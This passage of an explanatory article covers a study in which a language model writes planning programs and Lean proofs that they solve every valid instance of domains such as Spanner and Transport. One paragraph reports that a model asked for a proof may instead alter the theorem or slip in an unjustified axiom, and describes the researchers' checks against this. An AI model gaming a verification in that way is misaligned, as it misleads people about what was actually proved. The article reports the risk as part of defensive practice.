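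*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) presents MOOSE, a system that learns rules from training problems by working backwards from their goals. The paper proves that finitely many suitable training problems are enough to learn rules that solve all instances. This resembles a cutoff, with training problems in place of checked instances.

The proof requires, among other things, that an optimal plan for any single goal be shorter than some fixed number C. This can be true when a vehicle can travel between any two places in a single action. It is false for a robot that moves one cell at a time if corridors can be arbitrarily long, because the shortest plan for reaching the far end grows with the corridor.

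Programs written by language models can contain loops, so they can produce plans of any length. In an earlier study from 2026, Stein and a partly different group had a language model write Python programs that each take an instance and return a plan. The programs solved every test problem in 14 standard domains. The researchers had to analyse the programs by hand to find out whether they solved all other instances too.

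In the later study, Stein and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write both the program and the proof in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A small trusted part of Lean, its kernel, checks the proof. The theorem is that for every valid instance, the robot or vehicle can carry out the plan's actions in order, and the last state satisfies the goal.

In Spanner, one of the 13 domains, a man has to tighten loose nuts at a gate. Spanners lie along a one-way path from a shed to the gate, and each works only once. He cannot go back for a spanner he left behind, so a plan that collects too few leads to a dead end. The program makes him pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. The length of the path and the numbers of spanners and nuts are all parameters.

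For seven domains, the model produced a complete proof within four attempts. For the others, it replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go. Stein and colleagues then had it sketch the proof as a series of smaller claims and repair these one at a time. This worked for five more domains, including Spanner, where the model wrote 46 definitions and lemmas. Producing a program and its proof took 9 to 54 minutes.

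The program for the remaining domain, Transport, solved all the easy and medium test problems from a planning competition, but the model did not manage to prove it correct. The other 12 programs have proofs that cover every valid instance. The Transport program may well be correct too, since the researchers had proved the earlier Python program for that domain by hand. Rovers has a proof in Lean, although the researchers had no hand proof for its earlier program.

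A language model asked to prove a theorem may instead change the theorem or add an unjustified axiom. Stein and colleagues therefore check that the final file contains the exact theorem they asked for and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and they have Lean recheck the whole file from scratch. These checks make it unnecessary to trust the model, but one still has to trust the program that translates each planning domain into Lean.

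Stein and colleagues also supplied part of the content. They started from strategies that a model had written in the earlier study, which they checked and revised where necessary. They wrote the conditions that define a valid instance, such as having at least as many spanners as nuts, and invariants, such as that every nut is either loose or tightened. The model then proved that each action preserves the invariants. It also had to find the inductive arguments that extend the proofs from one size to all sizes, which earlier methods left to a person.

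The conditions need care because the theorem covers only the instances that satisfy them. If two conditions contradicted each other, no instance would be valid, and Lean would accept the theorem for any program. Conditions that were too loose would admit instances that no plan can solve, making the theorem false.

For this reason, Stein and colleagues left out Visitall, in which a robot has to visit the cells of a grid. Their earlier version allowed grids with missing cells, and it is not straightforward to specify which of these the robot can cover. A complete rectangle doesn't have this problem because the robot can reach every cell.

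Even a proof for Visitall would solve an easier problem than r1's. The program would receive the whole grid as input and calculate the plan before the robot moved, and no other agent could change anything in the meantime. r1 has to decide what to do in each cell before it knows what is in the next.
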